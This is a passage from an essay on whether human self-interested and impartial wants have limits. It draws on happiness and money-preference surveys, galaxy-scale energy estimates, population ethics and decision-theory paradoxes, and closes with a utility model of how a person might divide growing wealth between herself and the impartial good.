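Money also can't buy what nobody sells, and today even a billionaire can't buy a thousand healthy years, a second body or a joy that no human brain can feel. If her happiness has levelled off, she may already have everything she could use, or the things that would make her happier may not exist yet. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, so we don't know whether she would be happier in a much richer world.

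Comparisons between people also mix the effect of having more with the effect of having more than others. A rich woman's house is comfortable and also larger than her neighbours', and some of her happiness may come from its being larger. If everyone became a million times richer, people would be more comfortable but no richer relative to one another. The surveys could therefore overstate how much general abundance would increase happiness, just as they could understate the effect of new technology.

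### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked people whether they want more, which happiness surveys do not do. The 7,860 participants, in 42 samples, imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and then chose how much money they wanted in it. They did this by choosing among hypothetical lotteries with equal chances of winning, because a direct question might have made them think of the long hours or the crimes behind a great fortune, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* The prizes rose tenfold at each step from \$10,000 to \$100 billion, and the largest would then have made the winner the richest person in the world.

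Someone with unlimited wants should choose the largest prize, since it was no less likely than the others. The share of people who did so ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose \$10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose \$1 million or less. Those who chose the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

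These answers are the best direct evidence that many people's wants for money are limited, but some are puzzling. *Quartz* reported the study's calculation that \$1 million gives a 38-year-old who lives to 78 just \$25,000 a year. Hardly anyone who thought it through would call that enough for an ideal life, unless they were also counting on a salary. Some people may have chosen a sum that sounded large but not greedy.

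The question also did not separate wants for oneself from wants for others. Bain reports that people who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values. Some people who seemed insatiable may therefore have had modest wants for themselves and large ones for everyone else. But a woman who wanted \$10 million for herself and unlimited good for others should also have chosen \$100 billion, because she could have given the rest away. If she chose \$10 million instead, perhaps giving did not occur to her when she was asked about her own ideal life, or perhaps she thought a vast fortune would spoil it. Either way, her answer is weak evidence about how much she would want for herself if the money brought no burdens.

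Economists who objected to the survey pointed to earlier work by Richard Easterlin. He had used American data from 1975 to 1991, in which people said which of ten goods, such as a holiday home or a second car, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rose as fast as incomes, so the gap between them stayed the same. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people. Bain's later essay *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial proportion had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money.

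The reanalysis removes what economists had offered as the main evidence that everyone's wants keep pace with their income, though Bain concedes that a list of ten goods can't show that somebody wants nothing else. Bain also quotes a journal editor, himself an economist, who told him that very few economists believe in literal insatiability. If so, the textbooks' claim that wants are unlimited is mostly a convenient assumption that economists need not defend as a fact about people.

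### What a millionfold increase would cost

Energy is a better measure than money of what a very rich civilisation could provide, because the value of money depends on what other people will sell. A person in a rich country uses roughly 10 kilowatts, including the energy that industry uses to make what she buys. Suppose ten billion people each used a million times as much. Each would have 10¹⁰ watts, about the electrical output of ten large nuclear reactors. Together they would use 10²⁰ watts, about one four-millionth of the Sun's output of roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

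If each of the twenty billion reachable galaxies had a hundred billion stars like the Sun, and ten billion people shared their light equally, each person would have nearly 10³⁴ times the energy she uses today.

We can put these numbers into the utility formula if we assume, rather crudely, that consumption grows in proportion to energy. With γ at 1.26, the millionfold increase would give a person 97% of what she could gain in a year from her full share of the galaxies. With γ at 1.05, it would give her 51%, and 10²⁰ times today's consumption, still less than a trillionth of her share, would give her 92%. A person with this γ is also satiable, although she would need far more than anyone has ever had. With a logarithmic curve, the millionfold increase would give a person only 18%. She would reach 90% with about one part in 2,400 of her share, but would need nearly half of it to reach 99%.

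So if what people want for themselves is roughly better houses, food, travel and medicine, and γ is 1.26, a tiny part of one star's output could nearly satisfy ten billion people. If γ is 1.05, bringing them all to 92% would take about 26 million stars like the Sun, which is still a very small part of one galaxy. The calculation would fail if people wanted something for themselves that is entirely unlike today's luxuries.

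### Years and copies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the value of additional self-interested spending typically falls quickly. But they think self-interested wants can coherently be linear in resources. For example, someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

The want for more life is the most familiar of these, since nearly everyone in good health has it. Satisfying it could also take any amount of resources. Suppose one person could store all the energy the Sun will give out over the next five billion years. Living on 10 kilowatts, she could last about 2 × 10³² years, and she would then want another star's energy to keep living.

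Her want need not be linear, though. If it were, she would be indifferent between 1,000 blissful years for certain and a coin toss between 2,000 years and immediate death. I expect most people would refuse the toss. But someone who refuses may still always prefer more years to fewer. If the value of her life grew with the logarithm of its length, for example, her want would be unlimited but not linear.

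Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could reasonably want to live forever. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973) he discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek who takes an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. Williams argued that anyone who kept the same character would end up like her, while someone whose character changed enough to stay interested might no longer have the same reasons to want to go on. If he is right, there is a point beyond which more years add nothing to a person's good. John Martin Fischer (1994) replied that many pleasures, such as music, good food and prayer, stay enjoyable as long as people space them well. Shulman and Bostrom add that boredom is one of the evolved mechanisms that limit human enjoyment, and that designers could weaken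 it in digital minds. The limit Williams described may therefore come more from human brains than from what a long life could offer.

The *Convergence and Compromise* essay also describes someone who values 2,000 identical blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Her want is unlimited by construction, because each copy takes about the same resources and adds the same value. Whether it is a want about herself depends on how she thinks of the copies. Another woman might want a few copies around other stars only in case an accident kills her, and a hundred might be enough to end her worry. Nobody has yet had to choose how many copies to make, so we can't say how common either attitude would be.

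### Collecting and rank

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a person who might want to own more galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items, or to have ever more shrines to herself. If the billionth galaxy pleases her as much as the first, her want is linear in the number of galaxies, and it is unlimited even if her life already has the most welfare a life can have.

Real collectors' wants are often less open-ended, since many collectors want particular things or a complete set. Someone who wants one spiral galaxy of every type could stop after a few dozen. A collector who wants every reachable galaxy also has a definite goal, so her want is bounded, but it isn't satiable because fulfilling it would take everything available. The last galaxy might even be worth more to her than any other, because it completes the set.

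Keynes's relative needs look insatiable for a different reason, which is that the resources needed to stay ahead of a rival can grow without limit. Suppose, as in another of the essay's examples, that two rivals each want more galactic-scale works of art than the other. Each time one builds a new work, the other has to build two to take the lead. They could use up all the matter within reach this way, although neither wants the art for its own sake. But the want itself is limited, because nobody can rank higher than first. One rival could satisfy it with a single sculpture if the other had none. Only someone who wants the largest possible lead, and not just to lead, has an unlimited want.

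A contest for rank also can't satisfy everyone. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the pleasure people take in status or in power over others is structurally scarce. If a thousand rivals compete for first place, only one can have it, no matter how many galaxies they share, although they could agree to compete in a thousand different contests.

### Goods not yet invented

A rich man in 1800 could not buy antibiotics, recorded music or a flight across the Atlantic. An estimate made then of how much money could do for him would have been too low because it left out later inventions, and ours may be too low for the same reason. But new inventions may not increase the amount a person can usefully spend on herself, because some of the best ones are cheap. A cheap pill that prevented depression might do more for a billionaire than everything else she owns.

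On their own, new goods show only that the ceiling is higher than it looks. If each invention added as much to a life as the last, an endless series of them would remove the ceiling. But if they added 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, and went on halving, the total would never exceed 16. We can't learn from the history of invention which pattern holds over millions of years.

### Minds that could benefit from more

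The largest increases in a person's own good might come from changing the person. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human biology limits how long we live, how much joy we feel and how much we benefit from further resources. They argue that digital minds might escape these limits, and that enhanced or uploaded humans might share some of the benefits.

Signals travel much faster in computers than in nerves, so a digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It would have to pay for more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the gain to be almost proportional to the cost at first, then to diminish as speeds near the limits of technology. Greater speed would enormously raise the limit on how much good the mind could enjoy in a calendar year, but it wouldn't remove that limit or change how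 much good could fit into a year as the mind experiences it.

Claims about intensity are more speculative. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have given us pains more intense than any of our pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains, and perhaps more so. If there is a most intense pleasure that a mind can feel, this too would only raise the limit on its pleasure. But Shulman and Bostrom also think it plausible that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. If welfare grows in proportion to the size of the mind, and the mind can keep growing as long as there is matter to build it from, a want for as much pleasure as possible would be unlimited.

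Redesign could equally make a mind easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. A person who could edit her own wants might choose ones that are easy to satisfy, particularly if she shared the galaxies with others.

She might also decline both changes. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radically altering a human mind could destroy personal identity, or other things about our nature that we value. Before accepting a mind the size of a planet, she has to ask whether the being who enjoyed it would still be her. If she thinks not, her wants for her own life give her no reason to pay for it, however happy that being would be.

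## Whether impartial concern has a limit

The planet-sized mind would be somebody, even if it would not be her. A woman who sees nothing in it for herself could still want it to exist for its own sake, and want another like it around the next star. When one person has enough, impartial concern can move on to someone else. The usual argument that it never runs out has four premises:

1. Each person's good matters equally.
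2. A person's good matters no less because many others already fare well.
3. More resources can always support more people.
4. Adding people with good lives makes the world better.

If all four premises are true, the second galaxy of flourishing people is worth as much as the first, and so is the twenty-billionth. Impartial concern based on these premises is therefore linear in the number of such galaxies.

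### Equal weight and room for more

"Impartial" mostly means that each person's good matters equally, but the equality has to hold across time too. If a woman discounts future lives by 0.1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about one 22,000th of a life today. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so settlers would take at least 2.5 million years to get there, and their lives there would count for practically nothing. Her concern would have a limit well inside our own galaxy, but it would hardly be impartial, since she would give strangers less weight merely for living later.

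Physical resources limit how many people there can be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and could sustain 10²³ biological people, at ten billion per star. The supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation could settle. If minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to about 10³⁸ lives per century. The number is finite because there are finitely many reachable galaxies, but linear concern requires only that twice the resources support twice as many good lives.

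The premise that other people's good fortune makes no difference is more contentious. Its general form, which philosophers call separability, is that people whose lives are the same under two options don't affect which option is better. Maximizing average welfare violates separability. Someone with that aim who could create a person with a welfare of 6 would have to find out whether the average so far, ancient Egyptians included, is above or below 6, which seems irrelevant to the choice.

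Anyone who thinks new good lives count but wants to avoid linear concern has to give up separability somewhere. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill on population ethics, cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. The theorem shows that, given some standard technical conditions, the only separable rankings of populations are those that add up everyone's welfare, measured from zero or from some other fixed level. Either sum doubles when the number of people at each welfare level doubles.

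Impartial concern can be unlimited without being fully separable. As Bostrom notes, someone might also value diversity, which may grow more slowly than the population. If each happy galaxy adds 1 and diversity can never be worth more than 100 to her, diversity could matter most to her for the first hundred galaxies. With twenty billion happy galaxies, it would make up at most one part in 200 million of the total value.

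### Neutrality about new people

Jan Narveson rejected the premise that adding good lives makes the world better. In "Moral Problems of Population" (1973), he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On his view, happiness matters because it is good for someone, and if we never create a person, nobody misses out.

If he is right, impartial concern covers only the limited number of people who will exist whatever we do. Suppose there are eight billion of them and none can have a welfare above 1,000. Their total welfare can't exceed eight trillion, however many resources they have, so a woman who cared equally about all of them would have a bounded want. If their tastes were ordinary, a tiny part of one star's output might almost satisfy it. So if each person's good has a ceiling, she can want good done without limit only if she wants new people to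 exist or values things that are good for no one, such as a wild valley that nobody visits.

Bostrom considers what utilitarians who agree with Narveson should think about settling space, and leaves open whether each person's welfare has a ceiling. If people with enhanced minds and indefinitely long lives kept benefiting from more resources, eight billion of them could use any number of galaxies, and even a 1% chance that some of them live to do so would have astronomical value. A utilitarian concerned only with existing people could then be required to do as much as one concerned with everyone who might exist.

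Counting only people alive now would lead to different choices than counting all possible lives. Bostrom calculates that someone who counts all possible lives should accept a delay of over ten million years in settling space if this lowers the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point. For someone who counts only people alive now, such a delay would defeat the purpose, because everyone she wanted to help would probably die during it.

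Neutrality about new people is hard to reconcile with other beliefs most people hold. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a child who will live in agony. But if new miserable lives make a future worse and new happy ones don't make it better, an empty galaxy is better than one with a trillion joyful people and a single wretched one. John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) raises another difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 5, or the same child with a welfare of 8. If having the child is exactly as good as not having it in both cases, then 5 is as good as 8, although 8 is plainly better for the child. The couple could reply that having the child and not having it are incomparable, but then their preferences are incomplete and the gamble test can't measure them.

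The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that on views like Narveson's, our obligations can depend on puzzles about personal identity. For example, a woman might copy her mind into a computer. The copy's happiness counts if the copy is her, because she already exists, but not if it is a new person, even though it would feel exactly the same. People can still be neutral despite these objections, and many probably are when they think about distant galaxies. But someone who wants consistent views may find it hard to stay neutral.

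### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even people who accept that new lives count may be reluctant to take the gambles that linear concern implies they should. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

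The prizes could equally be good lives for other people. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of valuing such prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless person would give up any sure good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. A timid person will at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. A person with non-transitive preferences can think every swap is an improvement and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

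Suppose a person values a chance at a prize by multiplying its probability by the prize's value. If there is no limit to how much value they can place on a prize, they are reckless. For any sure thing, some prize is worth more than a trillion times as much, and they would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that prize.

People whose impartial concern has a ceiling are timid, meaning that they sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however large it is. Suppose someone values *r* galaxies in good use at *r*/(1 + *r*) and starts with one galaxy for certain. After three swaps, each for a slightly lower chance of more galaxies, she has a 99.7% chance of a thousand galaxies, which is worth 0.996007 to her. A fourth swap would lower her chance to 99.6006%. No prize is worth more than 1 to her, so this swap would be worth at most 0.996006, and she would refuse it no matter how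 many galaxies it offered.

The reachable universe is finite, so the devil arguably can't deliver what he offers. Starting from one galaxy, he would reach ten billion after ten swaps, when the chance of winning is still 99%. But gambles that look almost as reckless fit within the reachable universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If each reachable galaxy has a hundred billion stars, someone with linear concern should consider the gamble more than 10¹⁶ times as good as the utopia.

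Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing also has drawbacks, since timid people must be implausibly averse to risk, and events in remote regions of space and time, which nobody can influence, could determine which of their options is best. They are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, because another year of misery doesn't seem less bad when it follows many others. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds differently to their paradox, treating decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge and that we can sometimes set aside without being irrational. Someone who agreed could care linearly about others and still decline the devil's later offers, but we could then no longer infer from her choices between gambles how much she values the largest futures.

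### A lottery that is better than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that preferences without a ceiling lead to contradictions. Suppose there are prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on without end. A lottery gives a half chance of the first prize, a quarter chance of the second, an eighth chance of the third, and so on. Now replace each prize with a coin toss between the next prize up and nothing. A coin toss for 3 is worth 1.5, which is more than 1, and every other replacement is also an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. But it gives the same chance as the old lottery of winning 3, 9, 27 and every larger prize, and no chance of winning 1, so it should also be worse.

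But the new lottery differs from the old one only in giving a half chance of nothing instead of a half chance of 1. It still gives a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 9, and so on. So the new lottery is also worse than the old one.

A person could escape the contradiction by accepting a ceiling, by denying that improving every prize in a lottery improves the lottery, or by refusing to rank lotteries like this one. Scott Garrabrant defends something like the last option in a comment on the post. He thinks unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are also sufficiently unlikely. In Christiano's lottery the prizes triple at each step while the chances only halve, so its expected value is infinite. If each chance were a quarter of the one before, no contradiction would follow. But it is hard to be confident that real probabilities fall that fast. A description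 of an unimaginably large universe can be almost as short as a description of ours, and it isn't clear why we should consider the larger universe so much less likely.

Even if Christiano is right, any limit avoids the contradiction, including one too high to affect choices about the reachable galaxies. A low limit needs separate support, such as people's reluctance to risk a good world for a tiny chance of a better one.

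### Copies that add less

A limit on impartial concern might also come from the idea that each additional near-identical life adds less value. Forethought's draft compares two worlds with the same vast population. In one, people lead very good, extraordinarily diverse lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. The world of copies has more total welfare and more equality, so it is better according to nearly every standard theory, but MacAskill finds it impoverished. He also thinks a civilisation with digital minds could face this choice, because it could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and run it everywhere.

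MacAskill's alternative, the Saturation View, uses an imaginary map of every possible kind of experience. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it, each spot has a maximum brightness, and the value of a world depends on how much of the map it lights. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* units of welfare at a spot make it *x*/(1 + *x*) bright. Six units at one spot give a brightness of 0.86, while two units at each of three distant spots give a total of 2. MacAskill assumes that the whole map can hold only a finite amount of light, so value has an upper limit. The view also gives someone a reason to stop trading with the devil, because at some point ten times as much welfare could only mean more of what already exists in abundance.

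The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* applies the same intuition to whole worlds, suggesting that people find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one. MacAskill's draft claims that few people offered an enormously long life would spend it repeating their single best moment, even if they could never get bored. He argues that if variety matters within a life, it probably also matters somewhat across lives.

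Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, replies that the same objection would count against valuing art, knowledge or nature for anything beyond their benefits to people. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. If variety mattered only for this reason, it would give us no grounds to think that each additional good life adds less value.

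The ceiling could also be very high. On MacAskill's preferred version, a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one kind of life, and trillions of trillions of different kinds to approach the limit for the world. If someone accepted figures like these, a hundred billion happy people would give her only a tiny part of what she wants.

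MacAskill regards an argument about suffering as the strongest against his view. If additional suffering also matters less as the total grows, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, one barely good new life could justify any amount more. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives the example of sending infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person can eat an M&M, which could be an improvement if the world already had plenty of both bliss and torment. If suffering instead adds up without limit, reckless gambles would again be justified, this time to avoid tiny chances of vast suffering.

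### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most ceilings on value wouldn't make a person easy to satisfy. They think the most natural ceiling is on the value of the whole universe. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity could then make only a tiny difference to the total value. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens is almost straight, so each galaxy that humanity settles would add almost as much value as the one before.

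Suppose the value of the universe is *r*/(1 + *r*), which has a very low ceiling, and that aliens already have 10¹⁵ galaxies in good use. The universe is then so close to its ceiling that humanity can hardly improve it, but the second ten billion galaxies humanity settles still add 99.998% as much value as the first. The gamble test compares extinction with the best humanity could do, and the aliens' galaxies are there in both cases. On that scale, ten billion galaxies score just over 0.5 and one galaxy scores almost nothing, as they would for someone with no ceiling.

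This argument depends on the aliens existing. If Earth has the only life in the universe, the same formula makes a person very easy to satisfy. So whether she should risk the common-sense utopia for something better depends on the number of civilisations in places nobody will ever observe. Beckstead and Thomas warned about this sort of oddity. An infinite universe is even more awkward for the Saturation View, because it may already contain an unlimited supply of every kind of experience. Forethought's draft concedes that we may live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards counting another good life there as an infinitesimal improvement.

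### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A person can avoid this dependence on aliens by applying the ceiling to the value humanity adds. If that ceiling is low enough, the common-sense utopia can be mostly great however many aliens there are. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such preferences violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

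*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example that we can restate in galaxies. A fair coin determines whether aliens have ten galaxies in good use or none, and humanity has to choose a plan before it knows the result.

| | Heads: aliens have 10 | Tails: aliens have 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Humanity adds 10, total 20 | Humanity adds 10, total 10 |
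| **Plan B** | Humanity adds 0, total 10 | Humanity adds 21, total 21 |

Plan A gives equal chances of 10 and 20 good galaxies in total, and Plan B gives equal chances of 10 and 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the universe is should prefer Plan B. But suppose a woman values humanity's own contribution, *d*, at *d*/(1 + *d*). Humanity contributes 10 galaxies for certain under Plan A, but under Plan B it contributes 21 if a coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. Any other galaxies come from elsewhere. Plan A is worth 0.91 to her and Plan B only 0.48. She would choose Plan A even if Plan B offered a billion galaxies on tails, because a half chance of any contribution is worth less than 0.5 to her.

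Greaves and colleagues were writing about the difference an individual makes, but the same reasoning applies to humanity. They also describe how people who dislike risk in their own contributions can work against their shared goal. Two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed, so if both donors chose the risky project, they would certainly save four lives and do no harm. Each chooses the safe project instead, because each dislikes the risk of personally achieving nothing.

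The paper concludes that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but it does not deny that people have them. Someone may well care about what humanity in particular achieves, much as a donor may want the warm glow of having helped. But her concern is not entirely impartial, because she would accept a worse universe to make humanity's contribution more certain.

### Counting goods and bads

If a person puts a low ceiling on humanity's contribution, how demanding she is depends on how she counts suffering. Let *g* be the number of star systems full of good lives, *b* the number full of equally bad lives, and *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). She could count goods and bads jointly, subtracting the bads before applying the ceiling, which gives *f*(*g* − *b*). Or she could count them separately, applying the ceiling to each before subtracting, which gives *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*). Ten good systems and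 one bad one are worth 0.90 if she counts jointly and 0.41 if she counts separately. Five good systems and no bad ones are worth 0.83 either way, so the two methods rank these futures in opposite orders.

Counting goods and bads separately makes her fussy about tiny amounts of bad. A common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5 to her, which is just enough to count as mostly great. Suppose a civilisation fills all of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars with wonderful lives, except for one star system full of misery. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so this future falls just short of mostly great. With ten miserable systems, its value is 0.09. If each miserable system instead subtracts 0.5 with no limit, three of them make the whole future worse than extinction.

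Counting jointly does make her easygoing, but it has a strange result. A million galaxies of good lives and a million of equally bad ones cancel out, so together they are worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the same future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that if the bads have no limit while the goods do, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, and someone who counts jointly may end up favouring extinction.

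They conclude that few of the possible views are easygoing, and that those few are implausible. But a person who counts good and bad separately could be content with one solar system as long as it contained almost no misery, and settling more stars might worry her more than it pleased her.

### Most of the resources, and one use for them

Someone with linear concern needs a civilisation to use most of the reachable galaxies, and to use them in one particular way. The second requirement follows from separability. If each parcel of resources adds its value independently of the rest, some arrangement produces the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement could be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that fills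 every galaxy with something a tenth as efficient produces only a tenth as much value as the best future.

For people with a low ceiling, quantity can make up for poor quality. If humanity settled all twenty billion galaxies and used them a billionth as well as possible, the result would be as good as twenty galaxies put to their best use. Someone with the *r*/(1 + *r*) curve would value this future about 95% as much as the best possible one, while a linear person would value it one billionth as much.

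How much this matters depends on how far the best uses exceed ordinary good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is probably huge, because in many other distributions, such as wealth and scientific citations, a few cases account for much of the total. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Dostoevsky, who said one could give up ten years of life for the moments of happiness he felt during his epilepsy, though they suspect he was exaggerating. These reports are weak evidence about what minds of a completely different design could feel, but human brains are so alike that the full range of possible experience is probably wider than anything people report.

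A good future may also need several things to go right at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model in which value is the product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only 0.07. If all five scores are random, futures have an average value of 0.03, and the best in a thousand has a value of about 0.48.

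People with linear concern also disagree about the best use of resources. If only pleasure matters, a universe of friendship, art and discovery could lose almost all its potential value, because the same resources might have produced far more pleasure. A universe of machines feeling simple pleasure could be nearly worthless if friendship and discovery matter too. Someone with linear concern therefore needs a civilisation that shares her idea of the good, or at least acts on it across most of the reachable galaxies.

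Valuing variety changes this requirement but doesn't make it much easier to meet. MacAskill points out that if the Saturation View is right, a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. That would happen if all those lives descended from or were modeled on human ones, and nobody ever created the minds least like ours.

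## How one person would divide growing wealth

A woman whose concern for strangers has no limit can still spend nothing on them while she is poor, if she values a dollar spent on herself more than a dollar spent on anyone else. Whether she starts spending on them as she gets richer depends on how quickly each kind of want becomes less urgent, so we need to put both kinds into one formula.

### A satiable want and a linear one

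Suppose she divides her wealth between herself and the impartial good, and values the result at

*V* = *c*/(*c* + 1) + *kg*.

Here *c* is what she spends on herself and *g* is what she spends impartially. The first term is the bounded curve from the galaxy examples, with a ceiling of 1. The second term is linear, and *k* is the value to her of one unit of impartial spending. If *k* is one millionth, she would need a million units of impartial spending to make up for losing everything she could ever have for herself.

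She does best by putting each unit where it adds the most value. When she spends *c* on herself, a little more adds value at a rate of 1/(*c* + 1)². This rate is 1 when *c* is 0, one hundredth when *c* is 9, and one millionth when *c* is 999. Impartial spending adds one millionth per unit no matter how much she has already given. She therefore spends the first 999 units on herself and gives away the rest.

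| Wealth | Spent on herself | Spent impartially | Impartial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 9,001 | 90% |
| 1 million | 999 | 999,001 | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 999 | nearly 1 trillion | 99.9999999% |

These are shares of her spending, which can differ greatly from the shares of value she gets from it. If a unit is \$20,000 a year, she spends nearly \$20 million a year on herself before she gives anything away. Anyone with her preferences and an ordinary income would look completely selfish.

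Weaker concern only delays the change. She stops spending on herself when *c* reaches 1/√*k* − 1, so if *k* were a million times smaller, she would keep only about a thousand times more. If *k* is 10⁻³⁰ and a unit is the energy a person in a rich country uses today, she would keep about 10¹⁵ units. If ten billion people divided the reachable galaxies equally, each would have nearly 10³⁴ units, so she would still give away all but about one part in 10¹⁹ of her share.

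In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a general version of the argument from abundance. They argue that most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences, and that the self-interested ones usually become less urgent much faster as resources grow. With enough resources, even someone with a weak preference for promoting the good would therefore want to spend almost everything on it. In a note, they represent such a person with a quasilinear utility function, which is linear in altruistic spending and has diminishing returns in self-interested spending.

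### Changing one assumption at a time

The argument holds even if her personal wants are not satiable. If the personal term is the logarithm of 1 + *c*, which has no ceiling, spending on herself adds value at a rate of 1/(1 + *c*), and with *k* at one millionth she keeps at most 999,999 units. She gives nothing out of a wealth of 10,000, one unit out of a million, and 99.9999% of a trillion. With γ at 1.26, the estimate from happiness surveys, she would keep at most about 58,000 units. As long as impartial spending never loses its value and the returns on personal spending keep falling towards zero, she will give away all further wealth once she is rich enough.

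Suppose her impartial concern has diminishing returns too, so that she values the result at ln *c* + *k* ln *g*. Another unit of wealth adds 1/*c* if she spends it on herself and *k*/*g* if she gives it away. She does best when these are equal, at *g* = *kc*, so she gives away the fraction *k*/(1 + *k*) of her wealth, however large it is. If *k* is one ninth, she gives away a tenth of her pay as a student and would give away a tenth of the reachable galaxies if she owned them. If *k* is one millionth, she gives away about a millionth of whatever she has.

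This formula gives constant shares only if *g* is her own contribution. If *g* were the total that everyone gives, donating another dollar would be almost worthless to her, because charities already receive billions. With *k* at one ninth, she would give nothing until she had nine times what everyone else had given. So a person who gives a tenth at every income probably cares about doing her part as well as about the total.

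A ceiling on impartial concern has less effect if it takes a lot of giving to get near it. Suppose the second term is *g*/(*g* + 1,000,000), which starts out rising by one millionth per unit and can never exceed 1. At a wealth of 10,000 or a million, she behaves almost exactly like the woman in the table. At a trillion, she spends nearly a billion on herself because both wants are close to their ceilings, but she still gives away 99.9% of her wealth.

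A linear want for herself does far more damage to the argument. Suppose she also wants copies of herself, and each unit spent on copies adds two millionths, without limit. She would spend 706 units on comfort and the rest on copies, leaving nothing for the impartial good however rich she became. If copies added only half a millionth per unit, she would never make one. When two linear wants could be met with the same money, all of it goes to the stronger one, even if the margin is tiny. The nationalist who wants as many of her own people as possible would leave strangers with nothing for the same reason, though her want is partial and not selfish.

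MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this limit. They think the argument shows that if anyone deliberately decides how to use cosmic resources, most will go to whichever preferences lose their urgency most slowly. But they do not consider it a strong argument that most resources will be used altruistically. The preferences that lose their urgency most slowly could be for copies or shrines, or for some ideology that its holders never examined. They roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, about 99 in 100 people with linear preferences would still want something else.

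### Measuring altruism separately from wealth

The woman in the table gives nothing at a wealth of 100 and nearly everything at a million, but her preferences never change. The fraction of wealth a person gives away is therefore a poor measure of how altruistic that person is.

*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) offers a different measure, based on a parent's choice that affects both herself and her descendant. Roughly, one parent is more altruistic than another if the descendant would always prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the descendant's tastes and whatever options the parents had. Both parents have the same options, so neither can seem more generous merely because she is richer. In the two-part model, if the other party wants *g* to be as large as possible, a woman with a higher *k* is more altruistic in this sense, because she gives at least as much from any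 budget as a woman with a lower *k*.

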